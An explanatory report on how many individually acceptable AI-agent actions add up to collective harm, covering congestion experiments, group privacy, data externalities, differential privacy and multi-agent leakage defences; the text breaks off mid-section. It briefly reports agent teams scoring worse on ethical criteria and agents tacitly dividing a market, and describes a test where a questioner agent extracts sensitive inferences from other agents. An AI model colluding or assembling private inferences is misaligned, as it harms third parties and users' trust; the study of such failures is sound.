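# Collective harms from many individually acceptable actions by AI agents

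## How acceptable actions can add up to harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, buying or filing a form, on behalf of a person or an organisation. Developers and users check most of those actions one at a time. Some harms get past these checks because no single action causes them. They result from the combined actions of many agents, each following its rules and doing what its user asked.

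Suppose a clinic's booking website can answer only so many requests a minute, and the clinic limits how often each visitor may send them. Several thousand patients have each told an AI assistant to look for an earlier appointment. Each assistant checks the calendar every few minutes, well within the limit, but together they send more requests than the site can answer. Some requests fail, and the assistants try again, as a person would, which adds to the load. The site slows down for everyone, including patients booking without an assistant. A technician checking the logs would find no visitor over the limit. Switching off one assistant would hardly help, because its share of the traffic is tiny, and its user would probably lose the earlier slot to someone else.

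The clinic is invented, but *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Sixteen agents, each instructed only to complete its own job, chose between two simulated servers, one able to process six jobs a round and the other two. In one version, every agent also received a report of how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All sixteen agents first went to the larger server, which turned ten away. Those ten then all switched to the smaller server, and the eight that still had no result all went back to the larger one. In each round, the other server sat idle. All twelve groups tested followed this sequence. The two servers together could have cleared sixteen jobs in two rounds, but after three rounds two jobs were still waiting. Groups that didn't receive the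 report finished sooner. This was a small simulation with one model behind all the agents. The servers had enough capacity, so the waste came purely from agents acting alike, whereas the clinic also has too much demand.

Assistants of this kind reached millions of people in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Regular use is lower. Just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week some weeks after launch, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

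Both companies market these agents as proactive. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses such as watching several websites for a suitable flat and noticing that a television bought weeks ago is now cheaper. Few people would check a shop's prices every day for a month after buying something, but an agent can do it for every purchase. Many agents doing this could overload a service whose owner planned its capacity around how often people check for themselves.

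### The terms

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *per-action check* tests one action or one agent without considering what the others do. The clinic's limit per visitor is one example. A *collective harm* is a harm that many actions produce together, even though none fails its per-action check.

To find such a harm, we have to look at a *population-level outcome*, a result that exists only across many agents or affected people, such as a rate, a total, or a gap between groups. For the clinic, it might be the number of requests per minute or the share of patients who give up, neither of which appears in any single assistant's log.

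The clinic could tighten its limit, but even though the limit applies to each assistant separately, the clinic would have to know how many assistants were calling in total to choose the right limit. If the total doubled, the limit would have to halve.

Economists call this an *externality*, an effect of one party's action on others for which that party does not compensate them. Each look at the calendar delays other visitors by a fraction of a second, and the principal has no reason to consider that delay. Often the agent could not take such effects into account either. In the experiments in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), which concern devices competing for things like charging slots, each agent decides at every step whether to request access without knowing the capacity or the number of its competitors. Not every externality is a collective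 harm. A factory that poisons a river also imposes an externality, but that harm has a single source that an inspector can find.

### How people check agents today

Permissions determine what an agent may access and which steps need human approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software that turns a model's output into actions can include approval checkpoints. Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT, completes a purchase only with the user's approval, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). This protects the user's money, but the user sees only one purchase and has no way to know how many other people are approving the same thing at the same time.

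Developers use human ratings of answers, or written principles, to train a model to decline harmful requests. The model then relies on the current conversation, where a request to look at a clinic's calendar is harmless. An assistant that declined would fail its principal for no visible reason.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes filters, or guardrails, that inspect a running model's prompts, outputs and actions, some before an action goes ahead and some afterwards. Their narrow view is partly a choice, because a company that runs millions of agents has the records it would need to count actions across them. But it doesn't have its competitors' records, and the clinic's visitors may come from all of them.

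Before release, developers typically test one system on a set of tasks and score its answers. Such a test can show that an assistant books the right appointment and keeps the patient's details private, but it doesn't show what happens when several thousand assistants are booking at once. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents and so have to study it at the level of the group.

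A property that every part has may not hold for the whole, which is called *non-compositionality*. For example, a bridge can be overloaded even if every lorry on it is under the weight limit for lorries. Some properties do carry over. If no agent can delete a patient's record, then no number of agents will delete one. But many actions that each cause no noticeable delay can together cause a noticeable one, because small delays add up.

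In the two-server experiments, Ezaki and colleagues also gave the agents numbers, with no instructions for using them. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each received a different one. With two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the groups with different numbers spread their requests better and completed more jobs. Yet the overall frequency with which agents chose each server barely changed, so an evaluator who recorded only that frequency would have seen almost no difference between the groups that did well and those that did badly.

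Großmann applies the idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. One piece of evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with teams of agents, all using models whose developer had trained them on the same ethical principles. The teams reached business goals more effectively but did worse on the ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies are therefore good evidence that safety training does not reliably carry over from single agents to groups in practice, but weaker evidence for the strict claim that even perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group. Proving that claim takes only one example, which can be constructed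 formally.

### Four routes from acceptable actions to harm

Facts that people separately tell AI agents can together reveal something private about someone else. Suppose a woman uses no assistant. Her sister asks one to compare cots, a colleague asks another to arrange cover for the woman's Friday mornings for some months, and a friend tells a third that the woman won't be drinking at dinner. None of them has revealed that she is pregnant, but anyone with all three facts could guess it. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes a similar concern about the facts on friends, family and contacts that could build up in Muse's memory. Companies may or may not combine what different users tell their agents, but the woman cannot find out, and she took no part in any of the three conversations.

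**A shared stock runs down.** A stock is a resource that shrinks with use, so using it now leaves less for later. For example, a firm might give its employees' agents a common monthly allowance of computing time. Every task is a sensible use of it, but the allowance is gone by the twentieth of the month. Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, call such shared resources artificial commons. Their examples include computing power, open-source codebases and public databases.

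**Demand exceeds a fixed capacity.** Here the resource renews itself, as the clinic's website does every minute and a judge's working hours do every week, but too many requests at once can overwhelm it. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Each person with a grievance is entitled to bring a claim, and the courts have to deal with every one. The paper's method cannot prove that AI caused the surges, and in almost all the cases people used AI to write the text and then submitted it themselves. The surges are early signs of what could happen when agents also do the submitting.

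**Many agents make the same choice.** *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments in which populations of 50 agents chose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. The harm here fell mostly on the side using agents. It can also fall on outsiders, as when many employers screen applicants with the same model and the same person is rejected everywhere.

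Real cases mix these routes. The clinic's website has too little capacity for the demand, and assistants make the overload worse by retrying at the same moment. The distinction still matters because the fixes differ. A bigger server helps with the shortage, but avoiding the wasted rounds in the two-server experiment required a way to make the agents act differently from one another.

### Neighbouring problems

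A rare failure can also do a great deal of damage when it is repeated many times. An assistant that books the wrong day once in a million bookings will do so about ten times in ten million, which Großmann gives as one reason why near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. Each of those ten bookings is a faulty action that a better per-action check would catch. The clinic's assistants, however, make no mistakes, so a flawless model would cause the same congestion.

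Collusion is different because the agents follow a common plan, which an investigator can look for. The agents in the two-server experiment moved together even though they exchanged no messages and could not see one another's current choices. Collusion is harder to distinguish from uncoordinated behavior in markets. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which agents divided a market between them without being explicitly told to, and from the outside a tacit understanding may look identical to similar reactions to the same prices.

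Collective harm also differs from misuse in which one ill-intentioned person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. In such misuse, the parts serve a single purpose and that person is to blame.

### Who argues that safe models do not make a safe whole

The general idea predates consumer agents. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argued that most safety questions can't be answered without specifying where and how a model will be used. It focused on context, and especially on malicious users who withhold it, whereas the newer argument doesn't depend on any user being malicious.

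Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that institutions can fail even when AI systems follow both their users' intentions and sound values. They contrast one toxic output, which developers can fix in the model, with a million coherent, policy-compliant submissions, more than an agency can review. Their worked example is a citizen who generates thousands of comments on a proposed regulation. A limit per person would address that case, but not the harder one in which thousands of citizens each send one comment.

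Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, reach a similar conclusion from a practical angle. They sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can act on the whole system, but nobody can do so on the open internet, where failures appear at the scale of the population. Lee and colleagues want a science of agent societies, which they define as large populations with shared rules and sustained interaction. The clinic's assistants would not qualify, since they interact only through the website they are slowing down, so collective harm can evidently arise among agents that fall well short of a society.

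Agreeing that individually safe actions can add up to harm does not settle what to do about it, including whether overseers should judge outcomes across a whole population at all. Schmitz and colleagues think governments can probably stop most flooding with tools they already have. The quickest are fees and similar obstacles, but these also keep out some of the people the service is meant for.

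## Finding who is harmed: group privacy and relational data

A collective harm can fall on people who have never used an agent. The pregnant woman in the earlier example never told an assistant anything, but three assistants together held enough information to guess her secret. If she complained, she would have trouble saying who had wronged her, because her sister, colleague and friend each had a good reason to say what they said, and each assistant may have kept its own user's details safe.

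Her complaint would be about an *inference harm*, which comes from a conclusion someone draws about a person rather than a fact the person disclosed. Privacy law mostly starts from the disclosure and gives rights to the person whose data a company collects, so it is a poor guide to everyone else the data affects. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have each tried to describe those other people and what they are owed.

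### Groups that know they exist and groups that don't

*Group privacy* is a group's interest in what others infer about it and what they do with those inferences. When the American legal scholar Edward Bloustein published *Individual and Group Privacy* in 1978, the typical group was one that people formed deliberately, such as a trade union whose members wanted to confer without outsiders listening. The group's privacy was the sum of its members' privacy.

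Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, started from that view and asked whether a group could also have a privacy of its own. They compared two kinds of property. A set of blue things is blue because each thing in it is blue, whereas a pile of light things can be heavy although nothing in it is. They were looking for a group privacy of the second kind, whereas Bloustein's is of the first.

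Researchers turned to group privacy because of how companies and governments now sort people. An analyst often doesn't care who anyone is and only wants people with some useful property, so the group doesn't exist as a group until someone has a use for that property. Taylor and colleagues give the example of passengers on a bus. Someone who wants to know which passengers need an adult with them will pick out the children, while someone offering a pensioners' discount will pick out the pensioners.

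The book also describes a project in the Dutch city of Eindhoven that exposed people in busy nightlife streets to scents, lights and colours meant to change their behaviour. People became part of the group by going out for the evening, without knowing it. Anonymity is little help in such a case, because the project acted on the whole crowd and didn't need anyone's name.

Members of a union know they belong to it and can elect someone to speak for them. People with the same inherited disease didn't choose to be a group, but they can find one another and organise. An algorithm might group people whose browsing suggests they are about to change jobs, only because an advertiser wants such a group. That group may last only an afternoon, and its members have no way of meeting.

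Some philosophers would nevertheless give such a group a right to privacy. They hold that information about a person or group is part of who they are, so adding a conclusion to it without permission interferes with them, even if nothing bad follows. On this view, the advertiser wrongs the job-changers just by creating the label. This view is too broad for finding harm, because it includes every helpful or trivial classification along with the damaging ones. It is more useful to ask what somebody does with the label and to whom.

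### Adam's photograph and Ben's detention

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) explains how data collected from one person can affect another. She distinguishes two kinds of relation. A *vertical data relation* links a person to whoever collects their data, as when someone accepts an app's terms and starts using it. Contracts and privacy law mostly deal with this relation. A *horizontal data relation* links people who share a feature, so that data about one of them informs decisions about another.

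Her main example is invented, but it builds on 2018 reports that the FBI had opened a database of prisoners' tattoos to nineteen companies and research groups so they could develop tattoo-recognition software. In the example, Adam's tattoo is photographed in custody, and a company uses the picture in a tool that identifies gang tattoos. The police then use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Ordinary privacy rights might be enough here. Adam had no choice about the photograph, but if the law let him refuse, he probably would, and that would also protect Ben.

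Viljoen then changes the source of the photograph. The company buys a social network for tattoo enthusiasts, where Adam, who has left his gang and regrets joining it, has posted the picture himself. He labelled it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. He has consented, and he approves of how the company uses the picture, but the police still detain Ben.

Many reformers want people to own their data, so that the company would have to pay Adam. None of the money would reach Ben, and the payments would encourage other people with the tattoo to post pictures of theirs. Other reformers want stronger personal rights over data, like those in European law. These would let Adam object if the company used his picture against him, but the company is using it against Ben, and Adam doesn't want to object.

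Even if Adam withdrew the picture, the company could learn the same thing from someone else with the same tattoo. Viljoen therefore treats the horizontal relation as one between two populations, which may overlap: the people from whom a company collects data and the people on whom someone uses the result.

Ben can contest his detention, and he may have a discrimination claim if the police are singling out one ethnic group. But these remedies come after the event and concern what the police did. Ben has no say over the collection of the data that made the match possible, and he would still have none if Adam owned the data or consented to its collection.

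The same data can also put some people at much greater risk than others. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs a doorbell camera and joins an app that shares alerts with neighbours and the local police. The camera also captures her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, though neither had a say in the decision. Both may gain some security from it, but Cara runs a greater risk that an alert will end in violence against her. A list of affected people that grouped the two together would miss most of the harm.

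### Who decides what the data is for

If consent can't be used to distinguish good data collection from bad, we need another test. Viljoen imagines two bodies that record every household's water use in a dry town, down to when people brush their teeth. Watercorp, a company, might use the records to charge more at peak times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers. Waterorg, the public water authority, uses them to plan fair rationing as the droughts get worse. The risk of shortages is highest in the poorest districts, where more residents belong to minorities.

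A consent test treats the two alike, since the result depends only on whether households agreed. It also does little for a resident like Cate, who worries that Waterorg might use the records against her. Opting out wouldn't help her, because Waterorg can learn about households like hers from her neighbours. If many people opted out, though, the rationing plan would get worse, and the poorest districts would suffer most.

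Viljoen concludes that the affected people need a real say in what the data is for. Residents have that say in Waterorg, through local democracy, but not in Watercorp. She thinks even compulsory collection can be legitimate when people have such a say. Her models include public data trusts, national statistical offices, and collectives in which workers gather their own data about working conditions.

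The comparison is persuasive, but Waterorg both answers to the public and has the better purpose, so readers who prefer it may simply approve of the rationing plan. The example is therefore a stronger argument against using consent as the test than for using democratic control.

### How other people's data makes privacy cheap

Economists describe the same problem through prices. A *data externality* is the effect of one person's disclosure on people who took no part in it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a platform that wants to predict the behaviour of two users, here called Ruth and Sam. Knowing everything about either of them is worth 1 to the platform. Ruth values her privacy at 0.5, and Sam values his more highly, say at 3. Their data is correlated, so anyone who learns about Ruth also learns something about Sam.

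The paper assumes an almost perfect correlation, but the mechanism is easier to see with a correlation of 0.9. Ruth is willing to sell because her data is worth more to the platform than to her. Her data removes 81% of the uncertainty about Sam, which is the square of the correlation. Sam values his full privacy at 3, but he can now protect only the remaining 19%, so he will accept 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 for his own data. His sale exposes Ruth in turn, and her price falls from 0.5 to about 0.1.

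In general, if Sam values his privacy at *v* and the correlation is *ρ*, he will sell for *v*(1 − *ρ*²). As the correlation approaches 1, that price approaches zero, however much he values his privacy. In the example, the platform gains about 1.3 and the two users lose about 2.8, a combined loss of 1.5 compared with no trade. Because trade can cause a net loss like this, Acemoglu and colleagues find that shutting down a data market would make people better off under some conditions.

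The example undermines the common argument that people who give their data away for almost nothing can't value their privacy much. Sam values his privacy a great deal and still sells his data, because withholding it would protect so little. But the overall loss depends on differences between people. If Sam valued his privacy at less than 1, the platform would gain more than the two users lost, though both users would still be worse off than with no trade. The combined value to the platform and users falls when people who don't mind sharing resemble people who mind very much.

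In the model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would work but is impractical, and a uniform tax helps only under some conditions. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer an intermediary that alters each user's data before passing it on, so that it no longer reveals anything about other people. Anonymising the data instead hides the person who shared it. Companies would probably resist, since what Ruth's data reveals about Sam is part of what they are paying for.

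Whether other people's data exposes someone also depends on what they have in common. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) contrasts two cases. If customers share the same underlying taste, a company with data from enough of them learns almost as much about any one customer without that customer's data. If their tastes are independent and they share only a source of error, such as having all answered a survey during the same heatwave, the others' answers on their own reveal nothing about a given customer's taste. So people whose records look alike expose one another only if they are alike in the trait that someone wants to predict.

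The effect can also pass from one company to another. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that tells a later seller about one customer. The disclosure changes what the seller believes about similar customers, and therefore the prices they face, although the firm has never dealt with them. The firm can profit from the disclosure even when the customers are only imperfectly similar. Such models show when the harm can arise, but measuring it in a real market requires data.

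Kasy's *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* compares data externalities with carbon emissions. One person's emissions don't noticeably change the climate that person experiences, but everyone's combined emissions may be catastrophic. In his example, employers want to avoid hiring people who will soon have children or relatives to care for. They collect applicants' plans under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is published. Each applicant can answer honestly without personal risk. But the employers learn from the combined answers which publicly visible features predict caring duties, and they use those features to reject future parents. The applicants would have done better if they had all withheld their plans, but none of them had an individual reason to do so.

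Kasy therefore likens this kind of protection to a subsidy for carbon emissions, because it removes people's reason to withhold their data. Viljoen doubts that pollution is a good comparison. A factory owner would get rid of the smoke if that cost nothing, but a data company wants the link between Adam and Ben, because it sells that link. Both can be right, since Kasy is describing the people who share data and Viljoen the companies that collect it. Factories sometimes find a cleaner way to make the same product, but Viljoen's point implies that this is much harder for a company whose product is predictions about other people.

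### Objections to group rights and collective control

A sceptic can say that Ben and everyone else with his tattoo are individual people, and that once we have counted the harm to each of them, there is no further harm to the group. Defenders of group rights reply that nations and companies already hold rights that don't reduce to those of their members. But nations and companies can make decisions as a group, which the job-changers cannot do. The defenders then point out that the law also protects infants, who can't act for themselves. But an infant can be hurt, unlike a list that an advertiser will delete by evening.

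People can have interests that no individual right protects, so although the sceptic seems to be right about who is harmed, this matters less than it first appears. Viljoen gives the example of Amy, who is in the first months of pregnancy and wants to keep it private. A company might learn this from her fertility app, or infer it with 95% confidence from what she has in common with other pregnant women. Amy's interest is the same in both cases, but control over her own data helps only in the first. To protect her in both, a rule would have to cover early-pregnancy data in general. Other women want to share that data with an app they find useful, so someone has to weigh their interests against hers.

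It is hard to say who should act for a group when its members don't know that it exists. Legislators have solved this for familiar groups by naming characteristics such as race, sex and religion in advance, so that nobody has to organise before the law protects them. That doesn't work for a group whose defining feature nobody foresaw. A collective lawsuit can bring its members together afterwards, but only once somebody has noticed the harm.

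Kasy suggests citizens' councils, in which a small random sample of the people whose data is involved would get pay, time and access to experts, and then make binding decisions about what an algorithm may be used for. Random selection suits a scattered group because its members don't have to find one another first. But a sample of the tattoo network's users could include Adam and might well leave out Ben, so a council on the tattoo tool would have to draw from everyone the police might use it on. Viljoen similarly objects that private data trusts, which pool people's rights over their data and bargain for them, often represent only those who supply the data.

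A majority may also govern data at a minority's expense. A street could vote overwhelmingly for doorbell cameras and leave Cara worse off. Viljoen replies that by democracy she means people standing as equals, which takes more than counting votes. She also wants special concern for some minority interests and would keep certain individual rights, such as a right not to be identified from population-level statistics. Taylor and colleagues make the more general point that fundamental rights have always served to limit what a majority can do.

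In a real case that Viljoen discusses, American immigration authorities bought phone location data from a company called Venntel and used it to identify and arrest people they suspected of being in the country illegally. Those authorities answer to an elected government, but undocumented immigrants can't vote for it. More democratic control of the data might not have helped them, but a firm ban on this use would have. Collective control therefore needs some rules that a majority can't easily change.

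### European proposals for group data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about identifiable people. It stops applying once a company has made its data truly anonymous, even if the company then uses patterns in the data to decide how to treat whole groups. Non-profits can act on people's behalf, but compensation still depends on identifying those people.

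The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, mentions "groups of persons". It bans systems that exploit a group's vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation, and it provides for some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on groups. Anyone could name most of these groups beforehand. The European Parliament's draft would also have let groups of people complain to a national authority, but the final Act leaves this out.

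Some legal scholars want to use the 2028 reviews of the AI Act and the GDPR to go further. They would define groups in the AI Act to include those an algorithm assembles without the members' knowledge, and they would restore the right to complain. Developers of high-risk systems would have to consider the risks to such groups for as long as a system is in use. In the GDPR, the term "data subject", which now means an identifiable person, would also cover groups, and companies that put people in groups would have to tell them about those groups.

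Restoring the right to complain looks the easiest of these, because the wording already exists and unions or patients' associations could use it straight away. It would do little for groups with no association to speak for them. A duty to inform people would help these groups more, but a company that holds only anonymous data would have to identify the people it has grouped before it could write to them. Treating a group as a data subject is harder still. If a group had the individual's right to erasure, for example, using it could conflict with the wishes of a member who wants the data kept.

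A group right could also make people careless. They might accept any terms they are offered because they believe the group's rights will protect them. This risk seems lower for the proposals that put duties on companies than for those that rely on members to enforce a right.

### From data to agents

Applying the theory to AI agents extends it beyond the cameras, apps and databases it has covered so far. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to find a flat near the hospital by the end of the month. The agent contacts letting agencies and mentions the nurse's shifts and deadline, because both help narrow the search. After several hundred similar enquiries, the software at one letting agency detects that hospital staff in a hurry will accept higher rents. Another nurse, who has never used an AI agent, then walks in and gets a higher quote.

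The link between the two nurses is the horizontal relation that Viljoen describes, and *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* models a similar effect on prices. Only the channel is new when an agent sends the enquiry, and it makes no difference to the letting agency whether a person or software typed it. But an agent may increase the amount of data shared. The nurse might have phoned five letting agencies and told two of them about the deadline, whereas an agent can send the full details to forty.

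Applying the economics to the agents' own choices is a larger step, because in the model with Ruth and Sam, people decide for themselves whether to share. An agent that weighed the matter carefully for its principal would conclude, as Sam does, that most of the information is already known, so sharing it does the principal little harm and may bring a better flat. Every other agent would reason the same way. If so, making agents more loyal to their principals would not remove the externality and might increase it, because a loyal agent has no reason to consider the nurse who walks in off the street. Experiments would have to establish whether real agents share data in this way.

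The companies that run agents could create the same kind of link internally. If a company adjusts its agents based on what worked for earlier users, one nurse's acceptance of a high rent could affect the advice the next nurse gets. Whether this happens depends on what data the company keeps and how it trains its models, which outsiders usually can't see.

The theory fits less well when an agent's actions affect others without revealing anything about them. If thousands of agents claim refunds whenever a price drops, a shop may shorten its refund period for everyone. The customers who lose out may have nothing in common with the agents' users except the shop. This is an ordinary externality, and it doesn't depend on anyone inferring anything about those customers. Viljoen's distinction between the people who supply data and the people it is used on doesn't explain the harm, though it is still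 a useful reminder to look beyond the agents' own users.

### Listing the affected groups

These ideas suggest a procedure for listing the groups that an agent affects. The procedure is an extension of the theory, and it identifies only people who might be harmed, so measurement is still needed to find out whether they have been.

1. Write down what the agent reveals and does for its principal, and who receives it. In the nurse's case, the letting agencies receive the shifts and the deadline.
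2. For each recipient, ask which decisions the information could change, and which feature of a person would trigger the change. Here the decision is the rent, and the feature is a hospital job combined with short notice.
3. List everyone who has that feature, whether or not they use an agent, and keep this list apart from the list of people who supplied the data. Add anyone whom the recipient might wrongly take to have the feature. Don't count accounts as people, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, several people in a poor community may share one phone.
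4. Divide the list by how much each person stands to lose. A higher rent is a nuisance to a nurse with savings and may leave another without a home.
5. Add the people who would lose if the agent kept the information back, like the residents of the driest districts in the Waterorg example.
6. For each group, note whether its members could know that they belong to it and who could speak for them. If nobody could, give the job to a named person or office.
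7. Go through the list again whenever a recipient finds a new use for the information, since a new use can create a new group from the same records.

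## Checking what separate disclosures reveal together

Suppose a firm lets its managers' AI agents ask the payroll system for salary totals. To keep individual salaries private, the system refuses any total that covers fewer than ten people. One agent asks what the twelve-person sales team earns in a month and gets £41,300. Another asks for the same total for the eleven sales staff with more than a year's service and gets £38,200. The second total leaves out only Priya, who joined in the spring. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract one from the other and find that she earns £3,100 a month.

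Both requests pass the system's check, and both managers may have had good reasons to ask. A higher minimum wouldn't help, because the subtraction works just as well with totals for 5,000 and 4,999 people. This is *compositional leakage*, in which outputs that reveal nothing sensitive separately reveal a secret when someone combines them. The pregnant woman's case works the same way, except that the pieces were facts about her rather than totals.

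### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy deals with the payroll problem by making the answers slightly random. Let *D* be the payroll file and *D′* the same file with one person's record changed. The system satisfies differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr(answer from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer from *D′* is in *S*).

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At zero, the answers wouldn't depend on anyone's record, so they would be useless. At 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so changing Priya's record can make any answer at most about 1.1 times as likely. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) uses a slightly looser version that adds a small constant to the right-hand side.

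The payroll system could meet this condition by adding enough random noise to each total to hide the largest difference one person could make. If nobody earns more than £10,000 a month, the standard method divides £10,000 by ε, so an ε of 0.1 gives noise of about £100,000. That would make the total useless for twelve salespeople who earn £41,300 between them. For 10,000 employees who earn £35 million, the total would typically be off by about 0.3%. Differential privacy therefore suits statistics about large populations and is of little use to a manager who needs an accurate figure for a small team.

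An agent can also ask the same question repeatedly. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the average of 100 answers has only about a tenth of the error of one answer. Under a rule called basic composition, the epsilons of the answers add up. One answer with an epsilon of 0.1 can multiply the likelihood ratio by up to e^0.1, or about 1.1, so 100 answers can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000.

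Suppose a snoop knows everything in the file except whether a court is taking money from Priya's wages to repay a debt, and initially puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against it. One answer can shorten those odds at most to about 905 to 1. A hundred answers could, in the worst case, turn them into 22 to 1 in favour. More precise accounting methods give a lower total privacy loss for the same answers, but every further answer still adds to it. The firm therefore has to set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when the agents reach it.

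Companies choose very different values of ε. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found values from 0.1 to above 10 in industry systems. At 10, a single release already allows the ratio of 22,000, so a company's promise of differential privacy means little unless it also states ε and the number of releases.

Suppose the payroll, pensions and expenses agents all draw on the same salary data, and each has its own budget of 1. Each stays within its limit, but someone who can question all three may learn as much as a budget of 3 allows. To prevent this, the firm would have to set one budget for the data and count every agent's answers against it.

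### Facts split across several agents

Adding noise to answers works for totals, but people mostly ask agents for particular facts. A pharmacy can't use an agent that sometimes gives the wrong answer about what a customer ordered. The agent has to either answer correctly or refuse, so it needs to recognise when a fact that is harmless alone would reveal something harmful in combination with other disclosures.

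Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can check what their separate disclosures reveal together. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each held part of the relevant information. In one, an agent could match customer numbers to names, another had their purchase records, and a third had insurance claims. Together these showed that a customer named John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, had bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and so was probably worried about his heart. A separate agent questioned the others one at a time. In some runs it sought a sensitive conclusion like this one, and in others it needed to combine facts for a harmless purpose, which the others should have allowed.

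The table shows results for three models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless cases in which it got what it needed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The same, with a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
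| Reasoning about what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Agents pooling their histories and voting | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With ordinary reasoning, the questioner failed against Qwen in 31.1% of sensitive cases and 31.1% of harmless ones. The rates for Gemini were also equal, at 34.1%. These agents showed no sign that they could tell dangerous combinations from useful ones. GPT-5 did much better, so newer models may need less help.

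Asking the agents to consider the questioner's aims blocked up to 97% of the sensitive cases, but with Qwen and Gemini it also spoiled more of the harmless ones. In the last defence, the agents shared the questions and answers they had each handled, but not their underlying tables, and any agent could veto a reply. This preserved more of the harmless answers than reasoning about aims did, and it did well with all three models. With Gemini, it achieved the highest average of the two percentages in the whole experiment, 79.8%. With the other two models, a simpler defence beat it by less than one percentage point.

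Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order, because they wanted to measure how much the agents would leak to somebody who already knew what to look for. Without the plan, a questioner of the same ability would probably learn less, so the measured leakage is close to an upper bound for that ability. A more capable questioner than the Qwen model they used might still learn more with the same plan.

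Every defence except ordinary reasoning also gave the agents a list of the combinations to protect, which somebody in a real company would have to write. The list did little by itself, with Qwen blocking 36% of the sensitive cases and Gemini 34%. The agents needed both the list and a way to work out what the questioner had already learned.

Pooling the histories also creates a new risk. The shared record holds every answer the agents have given, so an employee who can read it could work out John's worry about his heart without questioning anyone. For the pregnant woman, pooling might not be possible. If her sister, colleague and friend use assistants from different companies, those companies would have to tell one another about her to protect her.

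### Leakage limits in a chain of agents

Agents often work in a chain, where each passes its output to the next and only the last replies to the user. A natural safeguard is to limit how much each agent's output may reveal about the private information that agent holds. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examines what such limits guarantee for the whole chain. The paper measures leakage as mutual information, the amount by which seeing an output reduces uncertainty about a secret. Its limit, also called ε, is different from the ε of differential privacy.

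Asif and Amiri prove that if *N* agents each hold an unrelated secret and agent *i* has the limit ε*ᵢ*, the final output reveals at most the sum of 2^(*N*−*i*) × ε*ᵢ* over all agents about the secrets together. If every agent has the same limit ε, the bound is (2^*N* − 1) × ε, or 31ε for a chain of five agents.

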